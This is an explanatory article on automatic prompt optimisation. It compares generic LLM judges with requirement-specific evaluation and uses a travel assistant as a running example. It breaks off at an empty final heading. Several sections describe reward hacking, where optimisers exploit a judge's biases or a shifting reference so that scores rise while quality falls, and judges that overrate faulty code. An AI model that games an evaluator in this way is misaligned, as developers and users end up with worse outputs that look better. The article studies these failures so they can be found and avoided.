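# Automatic prompt optimisation with a generic LLM judge and with requirement-specific evaluation

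## How a prompt optimiser works and why it needs a score

Developers who build a product on a large language model usually write a prompt, a standing set of instructions that precedes every user's request, rather than change the model itself. Automatic prompt optimisation uses a program to improve that prompt. The program, called a prompt optimiser, proposes new versions of the prompt, runs each one on sample requests, scores the outputs and keeps the version that scores best. The model that carries out the task is the target model, and each version being tested is a candidate prompt.

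The score can come from a generic judge, a language model that gives an overall verdict on each output, or from separate checks, one for each thing the output must do. The optimiser selects prompts using only this score, so if the score ignores a quality the developer cares about, the optimiser cannot distinguish prompts that produce outputs with that quality from those that do not.

### A travel assistant

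*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies several applications, including a travel assistant whose prompt was found on the web. The prompt asks for a friendly, casual and enthusiastic tone and rules out bookings and transactions, but it doesn't mention weather or visas. If a user asks for a seven-day trip to China in July, a cheerful itinerary through Beijing, Xi'an and Shanghai that doesn't offer to book anything follows both instructions. The traveller may still arrive without a visa or spend the outdoor days in heavy rain.

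A requirement is a property that the output must have. Yang, Shi and colleagues drew up twenty for this task. Four of them are that the assistant must be friendly, avoid bookings, warn about weather that could disrupt the planned activities, and mention visa or entry rules for the destination. The tone and the ban on bookings are specified requirements because the prompt states them. The weather warning and the visa reminder are unspecified, though a traveller would probably notice their absence sooner than the lack of a friendly tone. The visa reminder is also conditional because it applies only to international trips, so a developer who tests the prompt only on domestic holidays won't notice that it is missing.

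Adding a line to the prompt for each requirement is sound when there are two, but it works less well as the list grows. Yang, Shi and colleagues found that models met a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when the prompt stated it alone. With nineteen requirements in one prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B, both models from 2024. Some requirements don't need a line at all. The models satisfied an unspecified requirement almost perfectly in 41.1% of cases, but in only 22.9% for conditional requirements, such as the weather warning. Which lines to include therefore depends on the target model, and a developer has to find out by trying.

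The effect of an instruction's wording is also hard to predict by reading it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, tested short instructions on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, with Google's PaLM 2-L as the target model. "Let's think step by step." gave 71.8% correct answers and "Let's solve the problem together." gave 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", which combines the two, gave only 49.4%.

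### The search loop

*A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques* (Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reduces many methods to one loop. The optimiser starts from a seed prompt, which for the travel assistant would be the developer's own, and a language model writes several variants of it. One variant may move the ban on bookings to the top, and another may add a sentence about preparing for the journey. The target model then answers the same training inputs, say thirty requests from travellers, with each candidate prompt. An evaluator scores every answer, and the optimiser averages the scores for each candidate. It keeps the best candidates and has the language model write new variants of those. The loop ends when the scores stop improving or the optimiser reaches its limit on model calls.

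In symbols, the optimiser looks for the prompt

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s\big(x_i,\, M(p, x_i)\big)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the training inputs, $M(p, x_i)$ is the target model's output for input $x_i$ under prompt $p$, and $s$ is the score of that output. For a maths problem $s$ can be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the average is then plain accuracy. An exact solution is out of reach, since the candidates include every possible string of words. The optimiser can only sample some of them and measure.

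An average also hides where a prompt is weak. Suppose candidate A scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 on three requests, and candidate B scores 0.6, 1.0 and 0.7. A has the higher average, 0.80 to 0.77, although B handles the second request better. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) would keep B as a possible parent of new candidates because it scores best on at least one request. But at the end, GEPA too returns the candidate with the highest average.

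In a run on GSM8K by Yang, Wang and colleagues, most of the improvement came in the first six steps. The starting prompt, "Let's solve the problem", scored 60.5% on the training questions. At each step, a language model received the twenty best prompts so far with their scores, plus three sample questions, and wrote eight new prompts. Step 4 produced "Let's break it down!" (71.3%), and step 6 produced "Let's do the math!" (78.2%). Step 107 produced "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." (80.2%).

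Their default run lasts 200 steps, which allows up to 1,600 candidate prompts. The optimiser tests each candidate on about 260 training questions, so a full run can produce more than 400,000 answers. That is too many for people to mark, so in practice a prompt optimiser needs an automatic score. Any fault in that score can therefore affect a large number of answers that nobody reads.

The winning prompt's score is also somewhat inflated, because the optimiser chose that prompt for doing well on the same inputs. A fair estimate needs a held-out set of test inputs that were not used to write or choose the prompts. For GSM8K, this set had 1,319 questions. The developers of DSPy, a framework for building programs out of language-model calls, recommend at least 30 examples for optimisation and preferably 300, with about 20% for training and 80% for validation. The validation examples help to choose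 the prompt, so they cannot also serve as the held-out set.

### A number to select, words to revise

Evaluation does two different jobs in this loop. A number decides which candidates survive, while written feedback guides the next rewrite. If the travel assistant's itinerary scores 0.6, the optimiser learns that something is wrong. If a comment adds that the traveller needs a visa and the itinerary does not mention it, the language model that writes the candidates has something definite to repair. With the number alone it has to hit on the visa reminder by luck, after which the number can confirm the find. (A ranking can stand in for the number. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization*, have a language model compare the outputs of two prompts and keep the prompt whose outputs it prefers.)

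GEPA uses text feedback to revise a prompt and a numeric score alone to decide whether to keep the revision. Its feedback function returns both the score and the text, which may be an error message or a list of the criteria that an output failed. A language model reads the text alongside the current prompt and a record of the run, then proposes a revision. The revised prompt enters the pool only if the average score rises on a small batch of inputs.

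The written feedback can therefore suggest a change that the score does not reward. Suppose the feedback is about missing visa reminders, while the score measures only how pleasant the itinerary is to read. The optimiser writes a candidate prompt with a line about visas, but the score does not improve, so the optimiser discards the candidate. A score that counted visa reminders would favour the line even if the feedback had not prompted it. A developer who says that an optimiser "uses feedback on the requirements" could therefore mean that the requirements are in the comments, in the score, or in both.

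### From APE to GEPA

The best-known optimisers differ mainly in what they show the language model that writes the candidate prompts. APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), described in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022), shows the model pairs of inputs and correct outputs, has it infer instructions that connect them, and selects the one that scores best. OPRO (2023), the method behind the GSM8K run, shows the model a ranked list of old prompts and their scores and has it write new ones. COPRO, an optimiser in DSPy, refines an instruction by hill-climbing. By default, a language model writes ten candidates in each of three rounds.

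Two more methods appeared in June 2024. In *TextGrad*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) replaced the ranked list with criticism. One model call comments on the output, another works out what the comment implies for the prompt, and a third rewrites the prompt. They called these comments textual gradients, by analogy with the numerical gradients used to train neural networks. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) introduced MIPRO, the basis of DSPy's MIPROv2, in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*. MIPRO has a language model write instructions from a summary of the data and the program, collects worked examples from past outputs that scored above a threshold, and uses a statistical model to pick promising combinations of instructions and examples. If the evaluator overrates an output, that output can end up in the prompt as an example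 for the target model to imitate.

GEPA, introduced in July 2025, revises prompts using the full record of a run, including the target model's reasoning and tool use, along with the evaluator's comments. Agrawal and colleagues report an aggregate gain across their tasks of 13% for GEPA and 5.6% for MIPROv2, with GPT-4.1 Mini and Qwen3 8B as target models. The two optimisers also differ in how they select candidates, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the written feedback.

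### Tasks without an answer key

Most of these methods were first shown to work on tasks with known answers. APE was tested mainly on short language exercises, such as forming plurals, and OPRO on maths and reasoning questions. GEPA's six tasks were largely competition maths, questions that require several searches, and claim verification, but they also included instruction following and protecting private data. When the answer is known, the score is easy to compute and hard to dispute. For example, if the answer to a word problem is 140, an output of 150 is wrong, however well it is written.

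A one-week trip to China has many good itineraries, so scoring by word overlap with a reference itinerary would penalise a better route for naming different hotels. Human raters could score itineraries properly, but they would be slow. Even one of the small optimisation runs of Yang, Shi and colleagues, with nine candidates and thirty training inputs, can produce 270 itineraries. The remaining options are a language model acting as judge, or a set of validators, each a script or a language model that decides whether an output meets one requirement.

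Either way, the developer now optimises a proxy score, a measured quantity that stands in for the quality they want. The two can differ, as Zhou and colleagues found in 2022 when they applied APE to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular falsehoods. One trained judge model rated how truthful the answers were and another rated how informative they were. Some of the prompts APE found achieved very high truthfulness with answers such as "No comment", which cannot be false but is unhelpful. The truthfulness judge had rated these answers correctly, but the developers also wanted informative answers. When they ran the search on a combined score for answers that were both true and informative, APE's prompts reached over 40%, against 30% for a human-written prompt. The target model was an early one, but the problem does not depend on the model's age.

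Evaluators differ in whether their instructions or code contain the requirements, and in whether they report on each requirement separately. A judge that receives only the travel assistant's prompt and an itinerary can find the friendly tone and the ban on bookings in the prompt, but it would have to come up with the weather and visa requirements itself. A judge whose instructions list all four requirements can still combine them into a single score. A score of 7 out of 10 could then reflect a missing visa reminder or a slightly stiff tone, while four separate verdicts would show which requirement was the problem.

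## What a generic judge scores

The short instructions given to a generic judge determine what it reads and what form its verdict takes. It may read the output alone, or also the user's request, the candidate prompt or a reference answer. It can rate one output, choose between two, or rate an output on several general qualities such as clarity.

### Ratings, choices and general principles

With an absolute rating, the judge reads one output and returns a number, say from 1 to 10 for how well an itinerary follows the travel assistant's prompt. Thirty outputs need only thirty judge calls, and the average ratings put every candidate prompt on the same scale. But the meaning of a 7 is undefined. If the judge gives almost every competent itinerary an 8, the averages for a good prompt and a mediocre one differ very little.

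A pairwise judge reads two outputs for the same request and names the better one, so it only has to detect a difference. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, compared the two designs on MS MARCO, a collection of questions with reference answers. They took the same 50 candidate prompts and picked a winner once by pairwise choices and once by ratings from 1 to 5, in both cases without showing the judge the reference answers. The pairwise winner did better on test questions in seven of eight combinations of judge model and task. (A language model gave those final scores too, though it could see the reference answers.)

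Pairwise judging requires many comparisons. Fifty candidate prompts make 1,225 pairs, and the judge has to compare each pair on several inputs. The results are also only relative. If prompt A beats B and prompt C beats D, those results don't show whether A is better than C.

ZERA, an optimiser described by Yi, Khang and Park (2025), in *ZERA*, gives the judge a fixed list of eight principles: completeness, conciseness, correctness, expression style, faithfulness, meaning accuracy, reasoning quality and structural alignment. The judge scores each output from 1 to 10 on every principle. It also estimates how much each principle matters for the task, as a weight between 0 and 1. The overall score of an output is

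$$u = \sum_{k=1}^{8} \alpha_k s_k$$

where $s_k$ is the score on principle $k$ and $\alpha_k$ is its weight. ZERA uses this total to pick out the best earlier prompt and the strongest and weakest outputs, and shows them to the language model that writes the next prompt.

The weights matter a great deal. On BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks, ZERA's prompts scored 59.8 with weights inferred by the judge and 42.6 with equal weights. An unoptimised prompt, which only told the model to choose an option and how to format it, scored 45.9, better than the prompts found with equal weights. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects, the gap between inferred and equal weights was smaller, 46.2 against 41.1. These figures appear to be for GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, since they match its scores elsewhere in the paper.

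ZERA's judge also sees the expected answer for each of its 5 to 20 training examples, and several of the principles depend on that answer. Completeness, for instance, measures whether the output includes the answer's key elements. For the travel assistant, completeness would cover visas only if somebody had written sample itineraries that mention them. Even then, a missing visa reminder would lower one of the eight scores, and good scores for style and structure could offset this.

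### Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization

Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization (SPO), which Xiang and colleagues introduced in February 2025, needs only a seed prompt, three sample questions without answers, and a short text of requirements, which may be empty.

1. The target model answers the three questions with the seed prompt. The prompt and its answers become the current best.
2. A language model reads the current best prompt, its answers and the requirement text. It notes what is wrong with the answers and writes a new prompt.
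3. The target model answers the three questions with the new prompt.
4. An evaluator, also a language model, compares the new answers with the current best ones. It does this four times in randomised order, because judges tend to favour an answer for its position.
5. If the new answers win, the new prompt and its answers become the current best. Otherwise SPO discards them and returns to step 2.

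The default run has ten rounds of eight model calls each. This is consistent with one call to write the prompt, three to answer the questions and four for comparisons. If that is the breakdown, the evaluator judges all three answers together, not individually.

The evaluator's instructions, printed in the appendix, are only a few lines long. The evaluator has to write a short analysis and then choose which of two responses, A or B, better meets the requirements. The instructions have slots for the requirement text and the two responses but not for the candidate prompt, so the evaluator judges a prompt only by the responses it produces.

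The developer decides what goes into the requirement slot. For BBH-Navigate, a task that asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, Xiang and colleagues entered two requirements, neither of which mentions correctness: the answer must come at the end in a given format, and the prompt must suit all the current types of question. For four open-ended tasks, including advertising copy and poetry, they entered "None".

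SPO uses only the evaluator's choice between A and B. The model that writes the next prompt is given the winning prompt and its answers, but not the evaluator's reasons. If the evaluator noted that an itinerary left out visas but still preferred it, that model wouldn't receive the note.

Xiang and colleagues tested SPO on five benchmarks with known answers, which they used only for the final test. GPT-4o-mini was the target model and the evaluator, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the prompts. SPO averaged 66.9 over three runs. OPRO, which scores its candidates against the correct answers, averaged 66.6, and the step-by-step prompt from which SPO started averaged 63.8. The test sets held between 150 and 461 questions, so SPO's 0.3-point lead over OPRO is too small to be meaningful. SPO did about as well as OPRO without using correct answers to optimise its prompts, and it cost much less, about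 $0.15 per dataset against $4.51.

The averages may understate how much the choice of evaluator matters. On BBH-Navigate, with Claude 3 Haiku as the target model, SPO's prompts scored 82.0 when the evaluator was GPT-4o-mini and 68.2 when it was the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But two tables in the paper give different results for what should be the same combination of models, so these numbers are a rough guide at best.

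The evidence is weaker for open-ended tasks, which are closer to the travel assistant. For these, Xiang and colleagues used the writing, roleplay and humanities questions of MT-Bench, a test of chat models. GPT-4o-mini chose between outputs during the search, and GPT-4o then compared outputs produced with and without the optimised prompts. Outputs from the optimised prompts won in every model configuration. This suggests that two related models from the same company tend to rate similar answers highly. The answers may also have been better, but the experiment can't distinguish better answers from ones that both models happen to favour.

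### Choosing which prompts to compare

SPO permanently discards a prompt when it loses on three questions, even if the loss was due to chance. Later optimisers keep more candidates and are designed to use their judge calls on the comparisons that are still uncertain.

The Prompt Duel Optimizer (PDO), which Wu and colleagues published in October 2025, compares prompts in pairs and records the wins and losses for each pair. It looks for the Copeland winner, which is the prompt that beats the most rivals more than half of the time. Comparing every pair would take too much computation, so PDO picks one pair per round using a method called Double Thompson Sampling.

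To choose the first prompt of the pair, PDO estimates each prompt's win rates optimistically where there are few comparisons, and drops the prompts that would still not lead. It then simulates a tournament for the rest. For each rival, it draws the prompt's chance of winning from $\text{Beta}(W+1, L+1)$, where $W$ and $L$ are the prompt's wins and losses against that rival. PDO selects the prompt that comes out ahead of the most rivals. To choose the opponent, it considers only rivals that the first prompt has not yet clearly beaten, draws again, and takes the one with the highest drawn chance of beating the first prompt.

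The random draws direct matches to uncertain pairs. After 7 wins and 3 losses, a draw still falls below one half about one time in nine, so the weaker prompt keeps getting matches. After 70 wins and 30 losses that almost never happens, and PDO uses its calls on other pairs. It also occasionally has a language model write variations of the current leader, which replace the weakest prompts in the pool.

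Wu and colleagues tested PDO on sixteen BBH tasks, with Llama-3.3-70B writing the prompts and judging the outputs. They compared it with SPO, two standard reasoning prompts and no added prompt. Averaged over ten runs, PDO had the highest accuracy on thirteen of the tasks. On Web of Lies, a puzzle about who is telling the truth, it reached 94.2%, against 86.1% for the next best method. On one seven-object logic task it scored 71.1%, below the 73.9% with no added prompt.

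PDO also lost to SPO on a task about geometric shapes, and Wu and colleagues traced the loss to the judge. When two prompts led to different answers, the judge picked the correct one only 59% of the time, compared with 85% on Web of Lies. PDO's method for choosing which prompts to compare couldn't make up for the judge's errors on the geometry task. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge, accuracy there rose to 87%, and PDO's prompts overtook SPO's.

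For the open-ended questions of MS MARCO, the judge's instructions listed accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity. PDO beat SPO here too, but the same Llama model had guided the search and given the final scores. Wu and colleagues therefore had four other models score the outputs of ten prompts from each method. PDO stayed ahead with all four, by 0.09 to 0.20 points on a five-point scale. Wu and colleagues also asked ten graduate students to compare outputs for twenty questions on which the Llama scores differed, and on average 87% of the students agreed with the model. This check is reassuring but small, and it covers short factual answers with a reference available.

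*UPA* (Unsupervised Prompt Agent; Peng, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026) arranges prompts in a tree, where each new prompt revises its parent. A run adds a hundred prompts. The judge compares each new prompt's answers only with those of its parent, on five requests, using a five-point scale from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with a tie in the middle. It scores each pair in both orders, and UPA averages the two scores. If the new answer gets 4 when it comes first and the equivalent of 3 when it comes second, the average is 3.5, which UPA converts to 0.625 of a win.

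Comparing each prompt with its parent doesn't show how prompts on different branches compare. UPA estimates this by multiplying the odds along each branch. Suppose a prompt beats the seed prompt 70% of the time, and a revision of that prompt beats it 60% of the time. The odds are 7 to 3 and 3 to 2, which multiply to 3.5 to 1, so the revision should beat the seed prompt about 78% of the time. With five requests per comparison, these estimates are unreliable, and the errors add up along a branch. UPA penalises prompts with uncertain estimates and keeps the top five. It then compares these five with each other on ten requests, fits a strength to each from the results, and returns the strongest.

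The last stage is worth running. When Peng and colleagues instead chose the prompt with the highest win rate against its parent, average accuracy on the five benchmarks from the SPO paper fell from 69.3 to 64.7. A prompt can have a high win rate because its parent was poor.

With GPT-4o writing the prompts and GPT-4o-mini as the target model, UPA scored 69.3, PDO 67.5 and SPO 66.3. UPA cost $1.41 per dataset. With a similar budget, SPO's score fell slightly to 65.2. A more expensive judge hardly helped UPA, in contrast to what Wu and colleagues saw on the geometry task. Replacing GPT-4o-mini as the judge with GPT-4o or Claude 4.5 Sonnet added at most 0.3 points.

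Much of the gain disappears on stronger target models. When Peng and colleagues gave GPT-5 the prompts that UPA had found for GPT-4o-mini, it averaged 91.4, against 90.0 with no optimised prompt. Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 87.0 with UPA's prompts, 86.2 with no optimised prompt and 85.9 with SPO's prompts. Searching for new prompts on those models might have produced better results. On MT-Bench, where a language model again chose the winner, UPA's win rate against PDO ranged from 51.7% to 66.7% across categories of only ten questions each.

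### What the optimiser maximises

All of these optimisers look for the prompt whose outputs the judge scores highest. How much accuracy, tone, length or safety affects the score depends on the judge's training and a few lines of instructions, and nobody has written these weights down. ZERA comes closest because its judge gives a weight for each principle, but the judge estimates those weights too, and the developer doesn't set them.

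In an invented example, a traveller asks the travel assistant to plan a week in China in July. Answer A is a lively day-by-day itinerary with clear headings and a warning about heavy rain. Answer B covers the same cities in a plain list, with the rain warning and a reminder to check the visa rules. The judge prefers A, even though it doesn't mention visas.

Suppose the judge's preference depends on four qualities with fixed weights. All the numbers in this table are made up to show the arithmetic.

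| Quality | Answer A | Answer B | Judge's weight | Developer's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant to read | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Clear layout | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Weather warning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Visa reminder | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

With the judge's weights, A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.61. With the developer's weights, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.89. A real judge contains no such table, and even if it did, the optimiser would not have access to it. The optimiser receives only the result that A won, which would be the same if B had been rude, had left out the weather, or had been almost as good as A. It therefore keeps the prompt behind A and discards the prompt that reliably produced visa reminders.

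A later candidate prompt could still restore the reminder. If it keeps the polish of A and adds a line about visas, its answers would score 1.0 in this example and win, provided the judge gives visas at least some weight and the difference is large enough to detect despite the noise in its verdicts.

One published example shows the kind of output a generic judge can favour. In SPO's advertising task, where the requirement slot contained "None", the test request was for email subject lines for a Black Friday technology sale. With the seed prompt, the target model (Llama-3-8B) returned three subject lines. After ten rounds, the prompt also included instructions to consider competitors and the target audience, give a rationale for every option, and suggest visuals. The model then returned a marketing brief with an audience profile, a list of competitors' strategies, and three subject lines,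 each with notes on its angle and brand voice. A language model had proposed the extra instructions, and the evaluator's choices kept them in the prompt. Xiang and colleagues present the result as an improvement, and it may be one for a marketing team, but someone who wanted only three subject lines would probably disagree.

UPA's prompt for writing tasks includes instructions to be creative, use vivid language and build a strong emotional connection. One sample request from Peng and colleagues is for an email to a supervisor that should be "short and to the point". GPT-5 wrote about 70 words without the prompt and about 110 with it. In this one sample, the optimised prompt worked against a requirement stated outright in the request.

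The judge's reasons can be just as revealing when there is a correct answer. Peng and colleagues print a verdict on two responses to a chemistry question. One settles on the closest option, and the other concludes that none of the options fits and then picks one anyway. The judge chose the first because it was "more structured" and had a clear conclusion. Those qualities often go with a right answer, but a confident mistake can have them too. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this general problem as a limitation of PDO, which optimises what the judge regards as quality and so may favour the judge's preferred style over the real aim of the task.

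### The case for a generic judge

A developer can start with a generic judge on the first day of a project. Wu and colleagues give the example of companies that want to deploy a text classifier before anyone has labelled a large set of examples. SPO needs three questions and costs a few cents, whereas requirement-specific evaluation needs someone to work out the requirements, then write and test a check for each one.

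A generic judge can also reward qualities that the requirements don't list. The best evidence is from BBH-Navigate, where SPO raised the score from 89.7 with its starting prompt to 97.2, although the requirement text covered only the format of the answer and the range of questions. The evaluator must have favoured sound reasoning, which the text didn't mention. For the travel assistant, a judge might mark down a route that doubles back across China or a day with eleven museums. Neither problem is covered by the twenty requirements that Yang and colleagues drew up, so a set of validators would pass both plans.

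However, that evidence comes from a puzzle, which a capable model can solve to identify the wrong response. Leaving a visa reminder out of an itinerary adds no error to the text. To mark the itinerary down, the judge has to identify the omission without any mention of visas in the text, and then give it more weight than good writing.

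## How search against a generic judge goes wrong

A judge that overlooks a missing visa reminder gets one verdict wrong, but a prompt optimiser that acts on that verdict may keep a prompt that omits the reminder for every later traveller. A search can also go wrong for reasons largely unrelated to the judge's preferences, such as too few test requests or a judge that compares the outputs with the wrong text.

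### The gap between score and quality

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines over-optimisation by comparing two averages. Let $\hat{J}(p)$ be the average score the judge would give to outputs produced with prompt $p$, taken over all the requests the assistant might receive. Let $J(p)$ be the average quality of the same outputs. If the optimiser moves from prompt $p_t$ to prompt $p_{t+1}$, the sign of over-optimisation is

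$$\hat{J}(p_{t+1}) > \hat{J}(p_t) \quad \text{and} \quad J(p_{t+1}) < J(p_t).$$

A search can raise the proxy score while quality falls. Wahi's account of reward hacking also includes searches in which the score rises but quality stays flat, and prompts that exploited the judge before the search began. Nobody can observe the true quality $J$ directly, so a developer has to estimate it with expert reviewers or independent tests, which are also fallible.

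If score and quality use the same scale, their difference is the proxy gap:

$$g(p) = \hat{J}(p) - J(p).$$

A gap between the judge's scores and true quality does no harm if it is the same for every prompt. If a judge gives every itinerary two points too many, prompts with a true quality of 7 and 6 score 9 and 8, and the optimiser still keeps the better one. It also doesn't matter if the judge scores beach holidays too high and city breaks too low, provided every candidate prompt is tested on the same requests.

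The harm comes from errors that favour some prompts over others. Suppose the judge adds two points only for lively writing, and only the weaker prompt produces it. That prompt now scores 8 against 7 and wins. In general, an optimiser prefers a worse prompt $q$ to a better prompt $p$ when

$$g(q) - g(p) > J(p) - J(q),$$

that is, when the judge's extra generosity towards $q$ is larger than the real difference in quality.

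Wahi uses a small calculation, with invented numbers and no language model, to show how this develops over a search. In it, a system can produce five outputs, and the scorer gives its highest ratings to two that are rare and poor. The simplest kind of optimiser samples several outputs and returns the one with the highest score. This table applies Wahi's formula to four sample sizes.

| Outputs sampled | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
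|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With eight samples, the optimiser often finds a good output that the system produces only 16% of the time, so quality more than doubles. With a thousand samples, it almost always finds an output that the system produces once in two hundred attempts. This output has the highest score, but its true quality is only 0.1. The scorer's errors are the same in both cases, but with eight samples the overrated outputs are too rare to affect the average. For the same reason, a judge that agrees well with experts on ordinary outputs may still fail on the outputs an optimiser selects.

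Selection can lower quality from the start instead of improving it first. This happens in a second version of the calculation, where the scorer overrates a worthless output that the system already produces half the time.

Keeping the search close to the seed prompt doesn't guarantee safety either. In another of Wahi's examples, a system produces three equally bad outputs equally often, and the scorer overrates one of them. A large change in behaviour reduces that output's share from 33% to 15%, while a change about twenty times smaller, by a standard measure of distance, raises it to 40%, so the smaller change produces the larger proxy gap. Closeness is also hard to judge from a prompt's text, since a one-line edit can change behaviour a lot and a long addition may hardly change it.

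### Consistent bias

A bias is consistent if it keeps pushing the score in the same direction. In a separate field report, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), Wahi lists studies from 2023 to 2025 in which judges favoured answers for their position, length or style, or because the judge's own model had written them. Wahi doesn't say how large these biases are, and measurements from a 2023 judge might not hold for a current one. Most of this literature is also about grading finished answers, without an optimiser.

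Some of these biases are more harmful in a prompt search than others. A prompt can ask for longer answers or warmer language, so a preference for length or style can favour one candidate prompt over another. A judge's preference for its own model's writing is probably less harmful. If every candidate runs on the same target model, that preference raises all the scores by a similar amount and leaves the ranking mostly intact. It would matter much more in a comparison between target models.

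The field report describes several months of prompt optimisation in 2026 at an organisation that uses language models to review contracts, check compliance and assess code. Wahi, the sole author, covers ten test suites of 9 to 100 cases, most with fewer than twenty. All the models came from one proprietary family, and each pass rate comes from a single run. Rerunning an unchanged suite typically changed the result by no more than one case, but Wahi did not measure this variation systematically. Nobody outside the organisation can reproduce the results, because the systems run on internal infrastructure.

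The clearest examples of judge bias come from the code-quality suite, in which a judge and human experts scored the same software on a five-point scale. One backend service reserved memory inside a busy loop and never released it, a fault that crashes the program under sustained load. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its idiomatic style and conventional names, while the human expert gave it 1. A user-interface component opened subscriptions and never closed them, so its memory use kept growing. The judge gave it 4 overall, and the expert gave it 2.

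A third piece of code contained real production credentials and silently discarded every error. The judge again gave 4 out of 5 and described the error handling as defensive. This time its assessment covered the relevant code but treated a fault as a strength. Telling the judge to look more carefully probably wouldn't correct this, and several rounds of rewriting its scoring rubric did little to improve its agreement with the reference scores.

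The judges were also sometimes too strict. In one contract case, a clause set an initial term of thirty-six months with automatic renewal, which broke the organisation's limits, and contained a stray semicolon. The system under test flagged the term and renewal, but the judge failed it for not flagging the semicolon. A human expert disagreed with the judge. An optimiser that followed such verdicts would favour prompts that look for punctuation mistakes.

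However, Wahi's code scores are for existing software, not for outputs from optimised prompts. They show that a judge can make large errors in a direction that a search could exploit, but not that a search has done so. They are also selected examples. Across all 54 code directories, the judge's average error before tuning was 0.67 points, so errors of two or three points were unusual. That average is partly a comparison between models, because senior engineers scored only 15 of the directories and a model tuned to match their scores labelled the other 39.

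### Selection noise

An optimiser can choose badly even when the judge has no bias. $\hat{J}(p)$ is an average over all possible requests, but the optimiser has only an estimate from a small sample, so it tends to keep candidates whose estimates are high by luck.

The size of the effect is easy to work out for a small search. Yang and colleagues, in the study that includes the travel assistant, allowed their optimisers nine prompts and thirty training inputs, and their generic judge rated outputs from 1 to 10. Suppose all nine prompts are equally good, and that the ratings of individual answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. (The 1.5 is an assumption for this example, not a figure from the study.) The standard error of each prompt's average is then

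$$\frac{1.5}{\sqrt{30}} \approx 0.27.$$

The highest of nine independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.49 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning prompt will look about $1.49 \times 0.27 \approx 0.41$ points better than it is. If the seed prompt is one of the nine, it wins on average only one run in nine. In the other eight, the optimiser replaces it with a prompt that is no better. Averaged over all runs, the developer sees an improvement of 0.41 points even though the prompt has not improved.

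This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but all nine prompts answer the same thirty requests. A hard request lowers every prompt's average by a similar amount, so that part of the variation doesn't affect which prompt wins. If differences between requests account for half of the variance, the expected inflation falls from 0.41 to about 0.29 points.

Noise can also hide a real loss. Suppose the judge gives visa reminders a little weight, so that a prompt that omits them has an expected score 0.2 points lower than one that includes them. With thirty requests and independent errors, the worse prompt would still get the higher average about three times in ten.

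Selection noise inflates the winning prompt's score more when there are more candidates and less when they are tested on more requests. With a hundred equally good prompts and thirty requests, the winner would look about 0.69 points better than it is, compared with 0.13 points for nine prompts and 300 requests. Requirement-specific scores have this noise too, since it comes from choosing the highest of several estimates.

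Testing prompts on more requests doesn't remove a consistent bias in the judge. If the judge adds half a point for lively writing, it does so whether it scores thirty answers or three hundred. A larger test set helps the optimiser find the prompt with the highest expected score, even when that prompt ranks first only because the judge overrates its answers.

### A moving reference

Developers sometimes ask a judge to score how well an output follows the prompt. During a prompt search, "the prompt" could mean the original, which stays the same, or the candidate, which the optimiser has just rewritten. If the judge uses the candidate, the standard changes along with the prompt being tested.

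Suppose, using invented numbers, that the travel assistant's original prompt states four requirements: a friendly tone, no bookings, a weather warning and a visa reminder. The target model always meets the first three but includes the visa reminder only 60% of the time. The optimiser then tries a candidate prompt without the visa line, and only 10% of answers include the reminder. Suppose also that the judge's score is the average share of stated requirements that the outputs meet.

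| Candidate prompt | Answers with a visa reminder | Score against the candidate prompt | Score against the original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the visa line | 60% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Deletes the visa line | 10% | 1.00 | 0.78 |

A judge that reads the candidate prompt rewards the deletion, because the model now obeys everything the prompt asks for, while a judge that reads the original prompt penalises it. The optimiser could get a similar benefit by weakening the line, for instance by changing "always state the visa rules" to "mention visas where helpful", because an answer with no reminder would then be easier to defend as obedient.

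A judge that reads the candidate prompt can also cause the optimiser to discard a useful addition. If the seed prompt doesn't mention visas, adding a line about them could raise the share of answers with a visa reminder from 10% to 60%. The judge would still lower the score from 1.00 to 0.90, because the prompt now contains an instruction that the model sometimes fails to follow.

A fixed reference prevents both errors, but the judge still has no basis for rewarding a visa line that the original prompt lacks. SPO avoids the changing reference because its evaluator never sees the candidate prompt.

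It is unclear whether the problem affected the experiments of Yang and colleagues. They say the judge scored how well outputs followed "the input prompts" and received the "prompt instruction" and information about the task, but they don't specify whether the instruction was the original prompt or the current candidate. Their results don't settle the question either. With the generic judge, the COPRO optimiser produced shorter travel prompts with slightly lower requirement accuracy, as might happen with a moving reference, but it shortened the product-description prompts even more and accuracy there rose. The moving reference is a sound argument about how a judge's instructions can fail, but this study provides no direct experimental evidence for it.

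### Tests against human ratings

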